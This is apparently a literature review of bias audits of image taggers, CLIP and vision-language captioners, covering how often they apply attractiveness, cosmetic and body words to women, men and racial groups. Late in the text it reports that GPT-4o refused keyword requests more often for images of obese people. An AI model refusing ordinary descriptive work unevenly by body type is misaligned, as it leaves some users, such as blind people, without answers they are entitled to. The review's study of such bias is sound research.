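Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, sent all 597 headshots to general-purpose taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM, Imagga and Microsoft. Three researchers sorted the tags by theme, and the team published them in a dataset that also includes human descriptions of the faces. One theme, "judgment", consisted mostly of words about physical attractiveness. Clarifai returned at least one judgment tag for 72% of the faces and Imagga for 98%. Google's only judgment tag was "beauty", which it gave to 32 people, all women. The taggers from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft returned none. All six taggers received the same photographs, so these differences came from the products.

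Clarifai and Imagga both returned the tag "sexy" for photos of people in grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. The researchers' percentages combine this tag with milder words such as "cute", so they don't show how often "sexy" occurred.

Clarifai gave judgment tags to 72% of the faces, but the words differed by gender. It gave "attractive", "cute", "pretty" and "sexy" only to women, and "fine looking" to both women and men. Women made up 51% of the faces, so even if every woman received a judgment tag, about two in five men must have received one too, either "fine looking" or the only other word in the group, "strange".

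Mention rates are even less informative for Imagga. If 98% of people received a judgment tag, only about a dozen did not, and the rates for women and men cannot differ by more than about five percentage points. Kyriakou and colleagues therefore compared the share of each person's tags that were judgments. Both services gave women a higher share than men. Gender accounted for 44% of the variation in that share for Clarifai and 13% for Imagga.

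Race accounted for less, at 7% and 4%. Clarifai gave Black people a smaller share of judgment tags than it gave Asian, Latino or white people, and Imagga gave Asian people a larger share than any other group. Katzman and colleagues' warning about the tag "beautiful" thus applies to a real product, because Clarifai tagged women's looks more than men's and gave complimentary tags to Black people less often.

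Clarifai also tagged people with "intelligence", although a neutral headshot contains no more evidence of that than of sex appeal. Of the 55 people who received the tag, 53 were men.

The identical clothing makes some false tags easy to spot. In the full output that Kyriakou and colleagues print for three women, Microsoft tagged all three with "necktie", although they were wearing T-shirts. Imagga tagged two of them with "beard" and all three with "man" and "handsome". It made the same mistake throughout the set, using mostly masculine tags for 465 of the 597 people and mostly feminine tags for only one. Some of its flattering tags for women were therefore masculine words such as "handsome".

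Nobody can check "pretty" in the same way, because the audit has no standard for whether such a word is true. The audit shows that women received more of these words than men under equal conditions, but not which part of the picture prompted them. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* cites earlier research in which makeup was among the features that commercial gender classifiers relied on most. If Clarifai's tagger also responded to makeup, some of its gender gap may be a gap between people with and without makeup.

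### Which faces received the compliments

*What is Beautiful Continues to be Good*, a companion study of the same faces by Matsangidou and Otterbacher, compared the tags with the human ratings. It used the output of Clarifai, IBM, Imagga and Microsoft from July and August 2018. Three English speakers picked out the 15 of the 220 different tags that could describe a person's looks positively.

The list of attractiveness words is rather broad, including "casual", "smile" and "smiling" as well as "sexy" and "pretty". Words from the list made up 4.58% of Microsoft's tags, the same share as positive-emotion words, which suggests that Microsoft's "attractiveness" tags were nearly all "smiling", even though the psychologists had chosen these photographs for their neutral expressions. The results for Clarifai and Imagga are more useful because both services had words that actually describe attractiveness.

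Faces that human raters had found more attractive tended to have more of their tags come from the list. The correlation was 0.25 for Clarifai and 0.32 for Imagga, so the ratings account for only about 6% and 10% of the variation. Face brightness correlated more strongly with Clarifai's use of listed tags, at 0.49 among men and 0.40 among women. For Imagga, the correlations with brightness were 0.38 and 0.32.

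Matsangidou and Otterbacher interpret brightness as a sign of youth, but race seems a better explanation. Ma and colleagues found that brightness belonged to a group of measurements that varied together in the original 158 faces, including nose shape and lip fullness. This group had a correlation of −0.93 with ratings of how Black or white a face looked. Clarifai also gave attractiveness tags less often to people with wide noses and thick lips. These results fit Kyriakou and colleagues' finding that Clarifai gave fewer judgment tags to Black people.

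The human ratings can't be used to judge whether such a difference between groups is justified. The raters compared Black women with other Black women and white men with other white men, so the scores are not meant for ranking one group against another.

None of the four taggers returned a word that judged anyone's looks negatively. Faces that the raters found more attractive also received more positive words in general, but attractiveness explained less than 1% of the variation for each service. On this evidence, auditors of taggers in 2018 had to look for unequal use of flattering words, since insulting ones were rare or absent.

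### The same faces in 2021

Companies say little about updates to their taggers, so *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (Barlas, Krahn and colleagues) repeated the audit in August 2021 with the same photographs. It covered five services, leaving out IBM's, which was about to close. The table shows the share of faces that received at least one judgment tag, and lists the tags.

| Service | 2018 | 2021 |
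|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 72%: attractive, cute, fine looking, pretty, sexy, strange | 99%: beautiful, cute, fine looking, glamour, pretty, sexy |
| Imagga | 98%: attractive, cute, handsome, pretty, sexy | 94%: attractive, cute, handsome, pretty, sexy, smasher |
| Google | 5%: beauty | None |
| Amazon | None | None |
| Microsoft | None | None |
| IBM | None | Not tested |

The average share of Clarifai's tags that judged looks had risen from 5% to 11%. Gender now accounted for 52% of the variation in that share, and Black people still received fewer judgments than the other groups. At Imagga the gender gap had narrowed, with gender accounting for 5% of the variation, down from 13%, but women still received more judgments than men.

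In the 2021 test, Google's service no longer returned "beauty" or any tags for gender or age. Google had announced the change to gender labels in February 2020. Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* quotes a spokesperson saying that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the service would return labels such as "person" instead. None of the 597 faces in the test received the label "person", but the service returned more tags for clothing and hair than before, including "cornrows".

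Barlas and colleagues point out that a missing tag may still be in the tagger's vocabulary but have scored too low on these faces to appear. The rates are also out of date, because the companies have updated their taggers over the five years since.

*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, presented in 2023, tested Clarifai and Amazon again on 400 photographs, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Clarifai still used the label "Sexy", but only on pictures that the gender-recognition test had classified as female. People with Down syndrome received slightly more of every other aesthetic label than the comparison group did. Amazon's tags mostly named objects, such as jeans and hats. The pictures came from web searches, stock sites and a collection of celebrity photographs, so differences in clothes, poses and styling may account for some of the gap between women and men. Using the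 Chicago photographs would have avoided this problem.

### Words a tagger could return

Several of the descriptors at issue appear among the tags, including "sexy" and the attractiveness words. The 2018 tags include "makeup" and the 2021 tags include "lipstick", both of which the researchers grouped with clothing. "Skin" appears as a body part, with no comment on its condition. None of the tags printed in the two papers refers to a large chest, body weight, acne or oily skin.

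The services may still have had such words in their vocabularies. Checking would require their full tag lists, which not all the companies published. Matsangidou and Otterbacher report that Clarifai said its general model recognised over 11,000 concepts, while the 597 headshots produced 95 different tags. A swimsuit photograph might produce others. For plain headshots, though, the audits give no sign that taggers ever commented on anyone's chest. They also don't give separate rates for "makeup" or "lipstick", so it remains unknown, even for 2018, whether taggers mentioned women's cosmetics more than men's.

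### Portraits of members of Congress

The Chicago photographs were taken in a laboratory, with the sitters in a standard T-shirt, so they differ from most pictures people have of themselves. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) uses photographs that are almost as uniform but in ordinary use, the official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress, which began in January 2017. The sitters have the same job, wear business clothes, look at the camera and fill most of the frame. Most sit in front of a plain background, many with a flag beside them. The researchers ran the portraits through Google's tagger and repeated the analysis with Amazon's and Microsoft's.

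Three of the researchers independently sorted Google's labels into categories. After adjusting for age, race and party, the estimated number of labels about physical traits and the body was 5.3 for a woman's portrait and 1.8 for a man's. The estimates for occupation labels were 3 for women and 4.7 for men. Men also received more labels about clothing.

The first of these comparisons is striking, but most of the paper's examples concern hair. "Beauty" was also more common for women, but the category is far too broad to use as a count of sexualised descriptors.

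Hair is useful to an auditor because anyone can see whether it is there. The researchers checked the portraits by hand and found that hats hid the hair of 2% of the women, while 3% of the men were completely bald and another 7% had hair only at the sides. Even when the partly bald men were counted as having no visible hair, women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have it. Yet Google's tagger returned "hairstyle" for more than half of the women and hardly any of the men.

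Unlike the Chicago audits, this comparison takes account of who had the feature. It works less well for the other hair labels. No congressman had long hair, so the label "long hair" reflects a real difference in grooming. "Brown hair" also went mostly to women, but judging that gap would require a count of brown-haired people, and the researchers counted only people with hair. The women's hair may also have been more elaborately styled, and the tagger may have responded to the styling. That might explain part of the gap in "hairstyle", but probably not all of it, since the label went to more than half of the women and almost none of the men.

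Even smiles are hard to check against the photos, and "oily skin" would be at least as hard. Google's tagger returned "smile" for over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men. One of the researchers counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men, which would mean that the tagger missed most of the smiling men. But many expressions were borderline, and the team advises against using such an ambiguous label at all.

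Some labels were wrong. All three services called adult women "girl", and Amazon added "teen" and "kid", although the youngest person in the set was 34. The researchers could be sure of these errors because, according to University College Dublin, the portraits come with records of each politician's age, race and gender, which users of a tagger normally don't have. Microsoft also returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits with neither in them. Like "busty" on a headshot, these labels describe things the picture doesn't show, so a fixed vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the words match the picture.

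Google's labels were more accurate, and Schwemmer and colleagues hired people to test them. Each worker saw 30 images with five labels each, some from Google's results for that image and others taken at random from different images. At least three people judged every image. They usually accepted Google's labels and rejected the random ones, and more of them agreed with a label when Google had given it a higher confidence score.

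From this the researchers conclude, as Katzman and colleagues later did, that labels can be "correct and biased at the same time". The argument is sound, but the test only partly supports it. The workers judged 9,250 pictures that the politicians had posted on Twitter, but did not validate the labels on the portraits. Random labels from other pictures are also easy to reject, so accepting "beauty" for a woman's photograph after rejecting "truck" does not establish that the photograph shows beauty.

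Google's tagger returned "girl" for about 5% of the images that congresswomen posted on Twitter and 1.5% of those that congressmen posted. The portraits suggest that the women posted pictures of themselves and the tagger labelled them as girls. Without a controlled set such as the portraits, researchers might conclude that the women shared more pictures of children.

### CLIP and the choice of labels

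Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Congress test on CLIP with two lists of labels. CLIP scores only the labels it is given, and the first list was the set of 300 occupations, so no appearance word could appear in the results.

The second list combined all the labels that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the portraits. With this list, CLIP gave "brown hair" and "blonde" significantly more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it gave more often to women were newsreader, newscaster, television presenter and judge.

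The researchers again used cut-offs of 4% and 0.5% with this list. Because CLIP's percentages add up to 100, at most 24 labels can score above 4%, while as many as 199 can score above 0.5%. If CLIP spread its percentages evenly across 300 labels, each would get 0.33%. A label that just passes the lower cut-off scores only about one and a half times that, and Agarwal and colleagues found that label quality fell at the lower cut-off.

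Lowering the cut-off from 4% to 0.5% changed the results for men more than for women. CLIP had given "executive" and "military person" only to men at 4%, but gave them to both men and women at 0.5%. The labels most typical of men shifted towards "suit", "tie" and "necktie", which the researchers call appearance words, although they describe clothes rather than bodies. The descriptive words that CLIP used for women remained uncommon for men. The 20 labels most typical of women included "blonde", "bangs", "pixie cut", "bob cut" and "hot".

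"Hot" is the closest label to a sexualised descriptor in the Congress results, but it is weak evidence. It appeared at a cut-off that allows many poor matches, and without a sentence for context it could refer to the weather. CLIP could assign the label only because one of the three commercial taggers had already returned it for a portrait of a member of Congress.

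## Studies of free-text captions of faces and people

No published audit appears to have counted mentions of chest size, makeup and oily skin in free-text captions of neutral headshots. The closest studies count other things, such as gender words, or use other pictures, such as fashion photographs. They show some of the appearance words captioners use and which people they use them to describe. None is enough to estimate how often a captioner would call the woman in the grey sweater "busty" or comment on her skin.

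### Captioners trained on everyday photographs

In *How do image description systems describe people?* (2020), van Miltenburg found that early captioning systems wrote little about people's looks. Nine systems from papers published in 2016 and 2017, all trained on COCO, captioned the same 40,504 COCO photographs. To sort the results, van Miltenburg turned an earlier taxonomy of phrases about people into a grammar with 40 categories of modifier. In "a tall happy toddler", for example, the grammar classifies "tall" as a modifier of height and "happy" as one of mood.

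The nine systems produced about 133,000 phrases for people, with roughly 11 modifiers per hundred phrases. Together they used 14 of the 40 categories, and no single system used more than 13. (26 categories never appeared, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 27.) The grammar has 48 modifiers for build, but the systems used only "big", "small" and "tiny", sometimes for a crowd or a team. The 2018 taxonomy lists "heavy chested" under build, so it seems that none of the nine systems put a word like that before "woman". The grammar would miss the same description if it came after the noun.

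Three systems used attractiveness words, describing women as beautiful and babies as cute. The only possible case for a man was "a pretty young man", where "pretty" may just mean "fairly". Two systems mentioned hair colour, and only for women. The paper calls its statistics preliminary and doesn't give separate rates for women and men. A shortage of men can't explain the pattern, because Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky report in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) that these photographs show about twice as many men as women.

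The system that used 13 categories was trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the system's captions from human ones. Van Miltenburg suggests this may explain its wider range. If so, the training that made the captions sound more natural also led to more comments about people.

Zhao and colleagues compared three older captioners with three newer ones built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. All three newer captioners produced some offensive language, though apparently no racial slurs. One also used racial or cultural descriptors in 14 captions, and the human captions for ten of those images contained none. It described one group of people as "indians", which did not fit the picture.

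It is hard to predict from the training captions which rare words a captioner will use. COCO's training captions contain "Japanese" 69 times and "soaked" 61 times, but AoANet, one of the newer systems, generated "soaked" six times and never generated "Japanese". Body words may be just as unpredictable, so an auditor who counts them in the training data still has to count them in the generated captions.

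COCO also has too few pictures of some groups to audit captions for rare descriptors. Zhao and colleagues had workers label perceived gender and skin colour in 15,762 images, of which 226 were of darker-skinned women. If a captioner used a descriptor for these women in one caption out of 200, an auditor with one caption per image would expect to see it about once.

### Hair, makeup and body type in newer captions

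Newer models write much longer descriptions, and "makeup" was among the words that distinguished one model's descriptions of women from its descriptions of men. For *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations, including nurse, firefighter and CEO. Six systems each wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph. The researchers looked for words whose frequency differed significantly between groups, and listed about ten for women and ten for men from each system.

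The table below gives the words about looks from those lists, leaving out words for clothes, jewellery, gender, age and occupation. Length is in tokens, which here are roughly words and punctuation marks.

| System | Average length | Words typical of women | Words typical of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 140 | makeup | beard |
| GPT-4o | 109 | hair, back, styled | beard |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 64 | hair, styled | beard |
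| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61 | long, hair, ponytail | beard |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 61 | back, pulled, ponytail, long | short |
| Midjourney | 35 | feminine | handsome |

Most of these words concern hair, probably including "back", "pulled", "long" and "short". "Makeup" appears only for GPT-4V, which wrote the longest descriptions and so had the most room for it. The only attractiveness word in the table is "handsome", which Midjourney used mostly for men. None of the 12 lists contains a word for chest size, weight or skin condition, but this is weak evidence that the systems never use such words. A system could use "busty" only for women and still use it too rarely for the word to reach the top ten.

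The lists also don't show how often each word occurred. "Makeup" could be typical of women whether GPT-4V mentioned it for 5% of them or for half. The women in the photographs may have worn more makeup than the men, and the study didn't check whether it was visible. Each system's 5,600 descriptions of women cover only 350 photographs, so a few heavily made-up faces could account for many of the mentions.

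Appearance words also differed by race. "Braids" was typical of descriptions of Black people in three systems, and "skin" was typical of them in Llama 3.2 Vision, where it probably refers to skin colour rather than condition.

*Women Wearing Lipstick* (Sabir and Padró, 2023) proposed a score for how strongly an object in a caption is associated with a gender. Such a score can help to show whether lipstick in an image leads a captioner to write "woman". An audit of descriptors has to test the reverse, which is whether a captioner mentions lipstick because the person pictured is a woman.

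Roxo and colleagues used the celebrity pictures in CelebA, which are closer to headshots. They collected 300 descriptions from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 1,000 from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, each of a different person. For each model, they took the 100 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", and grouped those that tended to occur together. One of Qwen's seven groups consisted of "body", "type", "upper", "torso", "slender", "build" and "average".

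The researchers' prompt asked about body type, so Qwen's captions partly repeated the question. But Qwen added "slender" and "average", which can be hard to judge from pictures that show mainly a face. Llama's 100 most frequent words include none for build, even though it received the same prompt, so asking about the body doesn't affect every model equally.

"Chest" was also among Qwen's 100 words. It was in a group about clothes, with "neckline", "fabric" and "around", so it probably described the position of a garment or pattern. Neither model's list contains "makeup", "lipstick", "attractive" or "oily", although any of these could have appeared in captions too rarely to make the list. The study doesn't compare the words used for women and men.

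### Midjourney's "describe" function

Midjourney is mainly an image generator, but its "describe" function turns a picture into text. The captions can look like instructions for making a picture. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, found that they included phrases such as "in the style of" and the code that users type to set an image's proportions. They attribute these to training on captions from the web or from image-generation platforms. Huang and colleagues' lists for Midjourney similarly include coinages such as "womancore" and "chinapunk". If the function learned partly from users' prompts, its words for people, such as "handsome", may reflect the pictures that users wanted to make.

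Alenichev and colleagues used version 6 of Midjourney to caption 100 archive photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions in Europe and the United States that put colonised people on display. They collected 3,839 captions in July 2024 and counted five kinds of harm in 2,000 of them, 20 per photograph. Cultural erasure, such as assigning people to the wrong culture or presenting a forced display as a celebration, occurred in 54.5% of these captions. Essentialism, meaning stock labels such as "tribal", occurred in 41.6%, othering (presenting people as exotic or primitive) in 28.4%, infantilisation in 26.8% and dehumanisation in 11.1%.

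Some of the examples describe looks, although none of these categories is about them. Several captions described dark skin as black paint or charcoal. Another described a group of young women as having "white skin and deep black makeup and long eyelashes", which the researchers list among colonial assumptions about dark skin. Midjourney also produced the phrases "handsome muscular men in loincloths" and, for one woman, "exotic companion", which the researchers compare with the sexual imagery on posters for the exhibitions. An auditor could code these examples as cosmetics, attractiveness and perhaps sexual content, but the published counts don't separate them.

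The percentages apply only to this set of photographs. The researchers chose pictures that were already common online because Midjourney had probably trained on them. Midjourney's filters rejected another 34 pictures. The study had no comparison set, such as photographs of white people from the same period, and the researchers acknowledge that classifying captions by type of harm is partly subjective.

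For ordinary portraits, Midjourney's "attractive young woman" caption for the Tom's Guide selfie is a single example, so it shows only that Midjourney could produce the word "attractive". A proper count would not be a large project, since five captions for each of the 597 Chicago headshots would come to 2,985, fewer than Alenichev and colleagues collected.

### How the request changes the description

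A few words in a request can change whether a caption mentions gender. In *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) collected Spanish captions of 50 fashion photographs, half of women and half of men. Three chatbots, GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, each captioned every photograph twice. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Grok to describe the person in the image. Copilot answered that request with consistently neutral captions, so they asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead. It then gave a gender for half of the photographs.

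GPT-4o and Grok gave a gender for 90% of the photographs, although their prompts did not mention gender. Copilot stayed neutral more often even when the question mentioned gender, so this uneven comparison understates the difference between the chatbots. Copilot stayed neutral for 16 of the 25 women and nine of the 25 men, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. The annotators recorded gender and stereotypes but did not count appearance words in the captions.

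Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji found in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) that models answer differently when asked about a person's activity than when asked about the person's gender. They generated images of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, with 60 images for most occupations, and showed them to four open models. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used gender-neutral words. The fourth, a version of LLaVA, gave a gender in a minority of its answers, mostly male, but it gave one for 80% of the delivery drivers.

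The researchers then asked each model to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. For most occupations the models usually answered "male", with makeup artists the main exception. Each of the four models answered "male" for at least 88% of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women.

This second question doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell", much like offering CLIP only two texts. It shows which option a model favours when forced to choose, but is weak evidence of what the model would write in a caption. The pictures may also have been less ambiguous than intended. One annotator removed those with visible signs of gender, but even a faceless figure can have cues such as broad shoulders. An auditor who wants to know what users will read should give more weight to the answers to the open question.

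The wording of a request can also shift a description from looks to character. In the GDELT Project's *Gender & Race In LMMs*, an informal and undated test, GPT-4 gave keywords for photographs of six doctors. Most named visible things, such as silver hair, a red tie or a stethoscope. When the tester asked which emotions the same photographs conveyed, GPT-4 listed "professionalism" and "assurance" for one of the men, and "warmth", "kindness" and "joyfulness" among the words for the women. None of the keywords mentioned makeup or body shape. The test used only six photographs and one answer to each request, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

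Asking for more detail can produce more errors. The GDELT Project asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe photographs of business people "in extreme detail". The model described a man in a suit as wearing a casual shirt with rolled-up sleeves and having a tattoo on each forearm. It had already made this mistake when answering an earlier question, so the request for detail didn't cause it, but the longer description repeated it and added a blond hairstyle. Similarly, a captioner asked to describe a headshot in extreme detail may describe parts of the body outside the frame.

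Many prompts include an instruction to be objective, to prevent this. Roxo and colleagues asked for the most detailed and objective description possible, without subjective judgements. But "confident" was still among Qwen's 100 most frequent words, and "elegance" and "professional" were among Llama's. The researchers used only one prompt, so their results can't show whether the models would have made more judgements without the instruction.

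*ContextBias* (2026), an audit of image generators, uses a stricter prompt. The vision model must "describe only what is visually verifiable" and fill in a form with fields such as expression, activities and clothing. A model that followed the prompt would not call the woman in the grey sweater "busty", but it could still mention visible lipstick on women and leave it out for men.

Example captions in a prompt also influence the captions a model writes. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tests captioning by showing the model some captioned pictures, then asking it to describe a new one in a sentence. Every example caption contains a gender word, as in "A woman is walking her dog in the park." A model that copies this pattern will mention gender even when it otherwise would not. An audit of a captioner's normal behaviour should therefore leave out examples, unless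 the product supplies them.

Developers also influence the descriptions before any user types a request. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the neutral answers in their test to alignment training, in which developers teach a model how they want it to behave. The GDELT Project offers a similar explanation for GPT-4's factual keywords. Roxo and colleagues suggest that training may also explain why Qwen, when asked directly about a person's gender, warned that hair and clothes might not be conclusive. All three infer this from the models' answers, and none compares them with a developer's written rules for describing people. So if a model's captions never mention anyone's chest, these studies can't show whether its developer prohibited such comments or the model just rarely makes them.

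### Associations that stay out of the caption

A neutral caption does not mean that the model has no association to express. Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked for gender associations inside the four models, using a measure they call LALS. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which it updates at every layer of the network. The researchers convert a patch's numbers into a form they can compare with words, and find the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "girl". The score is

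(number of female words − number of male words) / 20

A patch has a negative score when more of its closest words are male than female. If 14 of the 20 closest words are male and six are female, the patch scores −0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average of the strongest 5% of patch scores.

Two checks suggest that the measure picks up a real signal. When the researchers shuffled the male and female labels on the words, 98% of the signal disappeared. They also trained a separate classifier on pictures of people whose gender was visible, and its results for the ambiguous pictures correlated moderately with LALS (0.52).

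For some occupations, including babysitter, the models' internal scores leaned female even though their output was "male" when they were forced to choose a gender. Female associations peaked in the middle and later layers and faded before the output, while male associations grew. Changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink considerably weakened the male association.

The same method would work with other opposed lists of words, as the researchers point out, so it could test whether a model associates words about beauty more with women's faces than with men's. Their own lists contain only gender terms. Appearance words may not take the same path through the network as gender terms, since developers may have put much more effort into neutral gender words than into neutral descriptions of skin or makeup.

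Researchers can also ask models directly about attractiveness. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared models' ratings of 102 front-facing photographs, with neutral expressions and standard lighting, with those of 2,513 people. The models systematically rated the faces as more attractive than people did. This tendency might make a model more likely to write "attractive" in a caption, but the ratings don't show how often a model mentions attractiveness when the prompt doesn't ask about it.

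*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, which are much newer than the models in the captioning studies. It used adjustable facial features to find what kind of face each model associates with "attractive". Across the four models, the values ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for feminine features and from 0.18 to 0.38 for masculine features with a receding hairline. This looks like a preference for feminine faces, but the uncertainty is large, and the two intervals overlapped in all four models. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the interval was 0.36 to 0.80 for feminine features and 0.12 to 0.52 for masculine features.

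## Controlled experiments on gender, body type and clothing

### Changing one property of a picture

Women and men in ordinary photographs also differ in makeup, clothes and backgrounds, so a difference in their captions may not be due to gender. A larger sample of web photographs doesn't help, because it would have the same differences. An experimenter can instead make versions of one picture that differ only in the property under study, and give each version to the model with the same request. If the descriptions of two versions differ more than repeated descriptions of one version do, the altered property is the likely cause.

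Researchers generate the pictures for these experiments because they cannot photograph the same surgeon, in the same pose, as both a woman and a man. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* uses SocialCounterfactuals, a collection of about 171,000 images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each set of images shows one scene of a person at work, such as a plumber or a pastry chef. The collection's creators varied the person and kept the rest of the scene nearly the same with a technique called cross-attention control. This technique reuses the generator's record of which words affected which parts of the picture, so that replacing a word mainly changes the part that word affected.

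The largest group of sets combines two genders with six racial groups, which gives 12 versions of each scene. Another group combines the two genders with five physical descriptions (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed), which gives 10 versions. The remaining sets combine the physical descriptions with the racial groups.

Some critics reject this kind of comparison, arguing that gender and race shape a person's whole life, so nobody can change them and keep everything else about the person constant. The researchers agree about people but reply that they are comparing images. That reply holds only if the generator changed nothing in the image except the attribute being tested.

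### The words for each group

The researchers gave the images to five open models: two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and the small LLaVA-Gemma. For each image, they collected three responses to each of five main requests. These asked for a description of the image in as much detail as possible, a backstory, a self-description in the voice of the person shown, five keywords about the person's characteristics, and five about their personality. None mentioned gender, race or body type.

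This produced 12.8 million responses. The study's total of 57 million also includes responses to other prompts, ratings of job performance and tests of instructions meant to reduce bias. For cost reasons, the researchers collected far fewer responses from GPT-4o, 78,000 for each main request.

To find the words typical of a group, they pooled each model's responses about that group and gave every word a score:

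s(w) = log₂[ (f_D / N_D) / (f_O / N_O) ]

Here f_D is the number of times the word occurs in text about the group, and N_D is the total number of words in that text. f_O and N_O are the corresponding counts for all the other groups combined. If a word occurs 12 times in a million words about young women and 40 times in nine million words about everyone else, it is 2.7 times as common for young women and scores 1.4. The researchers kept words that occurred at least ten times and scored at least 1, meaning they were at least twice as common for the group. They then had GPT-4 pick out those that referred to stereotypes about the group.

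The table gives examples from the five open models' lists for gender and physical description, sorted roughly by the codes used for captions earlier.

| Group | Body parts and sexual content | Cosmetics and skin | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | vixen | rouged, make-up, cosmetics, porcelain, freckles | pretty, beautiful, gorgeous |
| Young men | None | tanned, brown-skinned | handsome, good-looking |
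| Skinny women | sexy, seductive, sensual | lipstick, porcelain-like | pretty, beautiful |
| Skinny men | stud | light-skinned | None |
| Obese women | busty, large-breasted, buxom | pimples | ugly, unattractive |
| Obese men | belly, gut | pimples, sweaty | ugly, unattractive |

The lists for young women also include the body words "slender" and "petite". "Pretty" is typical of young women in four of the five models, and "handsome" is typical of young men in two. Most of the words for large breasts appear on the lists for obese women, which include "busty" in three models.

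The words models use for women also differ by race, which an average over all women would hide. In the sets that vary gender and race, "busty" is on the list of typical words for Black women in three models and for Latina women in three, but it is not on any model's list for Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern or white women. One model's list for white women includes "porcelain", "pale" and "dainty".

These are the clearest published examples of the descriptors at issue, but the lists do not show that they were common. Each model generated about 76,000 responses for each combination of gender and physical description, and a word needed only ten occurrences to qualify. "Rouged" could therefore be on the list for young women even if it appeared in only about one response in 7,600. The score also lacks a prior like the one in the log-odds method, so rare words can easily rank first.

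The GPT-4 filter may have exaggerated the contrast between women and men. GPT-4 was told which group each list described and asked to pick out stereotypes about that group, so it might keep "make-up" for women and drop an equally typical grooming word for men. In a test on 300 words, people agreed with 82% of the words GPT-4 picked out, but GPT-4 found only 29% of the words people considered stereotypical or offensive. A word's absence from a filtered list is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it more often for that group.

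The lists also combine all five requests, two of which encourage the model to invent details. Calling a designed character "gorgeous" is more appropriate in a backstory written for her than in a description of a photograph. Without separate lists for the plain description request, readers cannot tell which of these words would appear in a caption.

GPT-4o's lists contain no words for large breasts, but they include "curvy" for obese women and "cosmetics" for Indian women. The researchers lowered the minimum to three occurrences for this smaller sample, but very rare words could still be missing. The filter may also miss some of GPT-4o's stereotypes if GPT-4o shares GPT-4's blind spots.

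### Body type

How much the texts differed in toxicity depended heavily on what the models were asked to write. The researchers scored the texts with the Perspective API and, for each set of images, subtracted the lowest toxicity score from the highest. In the sets that varied gender and physical description, the average gap for the open models was 0.05 to 0.07 for detailed descriptions and 0.14 to 0.23 for keywords about the person's characteristics. Among the most extreme tenth of results, the most toxic text was about an obese person 60% to 80% of the time, although only two of the ten images in a set showed an obese person.

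Many of the words for obese people were judgements of character, such as "lazy" and "selfish". The models also used fewer words about competence for obese and old people than for others. When the researchers presented the person as an employee and asked for a performance rating from one to ten, BakLLaVA gave skinny women an average of 8.6 and obese women 4.8. It gave skinny men 8.8 and obese men 3.4. LLaVA-Gemma gave all four groups about 8, so the effect varies greatly between models.

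GPT-4o refused to give keywords for 5.9% of images of obese women and 4.0% of images of obese men, but for at most 1.5% of images of any other group. A blind person using such a system would be more likely to get no answer about an obese person than about a thin one.

Perspective also scores how flirtatious a text is, and these scores varied widely even among the plain descriptions. The average gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores in a set was between 0.24 and 0.36, several times the gap in toxicity. For most models, texts about tattooed, skinny and young women scored highest. Some gap would appear even if a model ignored who is in the picture, but chance would not keep favouring the same groups of women. The researchers compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human judgements, but not its flirtation scores, so a harmless "beautiful smile" might count as flirtation.

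Part of the toxicity probably comes from the language models inside these systems. The researchers replaced each picture with a sentence such as "You are looking at a picture of an obese plumber" and gave it to each system's underlying language model. The toxicity gaps from text alone correlated with those from pictures, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77. This fits the evidence that captioners rely on patterns in text, although nobody has repeated the comparison for words about makeup or chest size.

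Adding an instruction to the prompt helped some models but not others, so developers can't assume that an instruction that works in one captioner will work in another. When the researchers told the models not to base their judgement on race, gender, age or body type, the gap at the 90th percentile fell by 0.21, from 0.39, for the larger LLaVA but rose by 0.08 for LLaVA-Gemma.

### Clothing and emotion in CLIP

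Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer thoughts and emotions to women whom they see as sexual objects. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP has a similar bias in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*. They used photographs from the Sexual OBjectification and EMotion Database, which contains 28 pictures of each of ten white women. Each picture shows a woman from the waist up, wearing either a black shirt or a black bra. Her expression is neutral or shows weak or strong anger, sadness or happiness. Since the same ten women appear in both kinds of clothing, differences between their faces can't explain the results.

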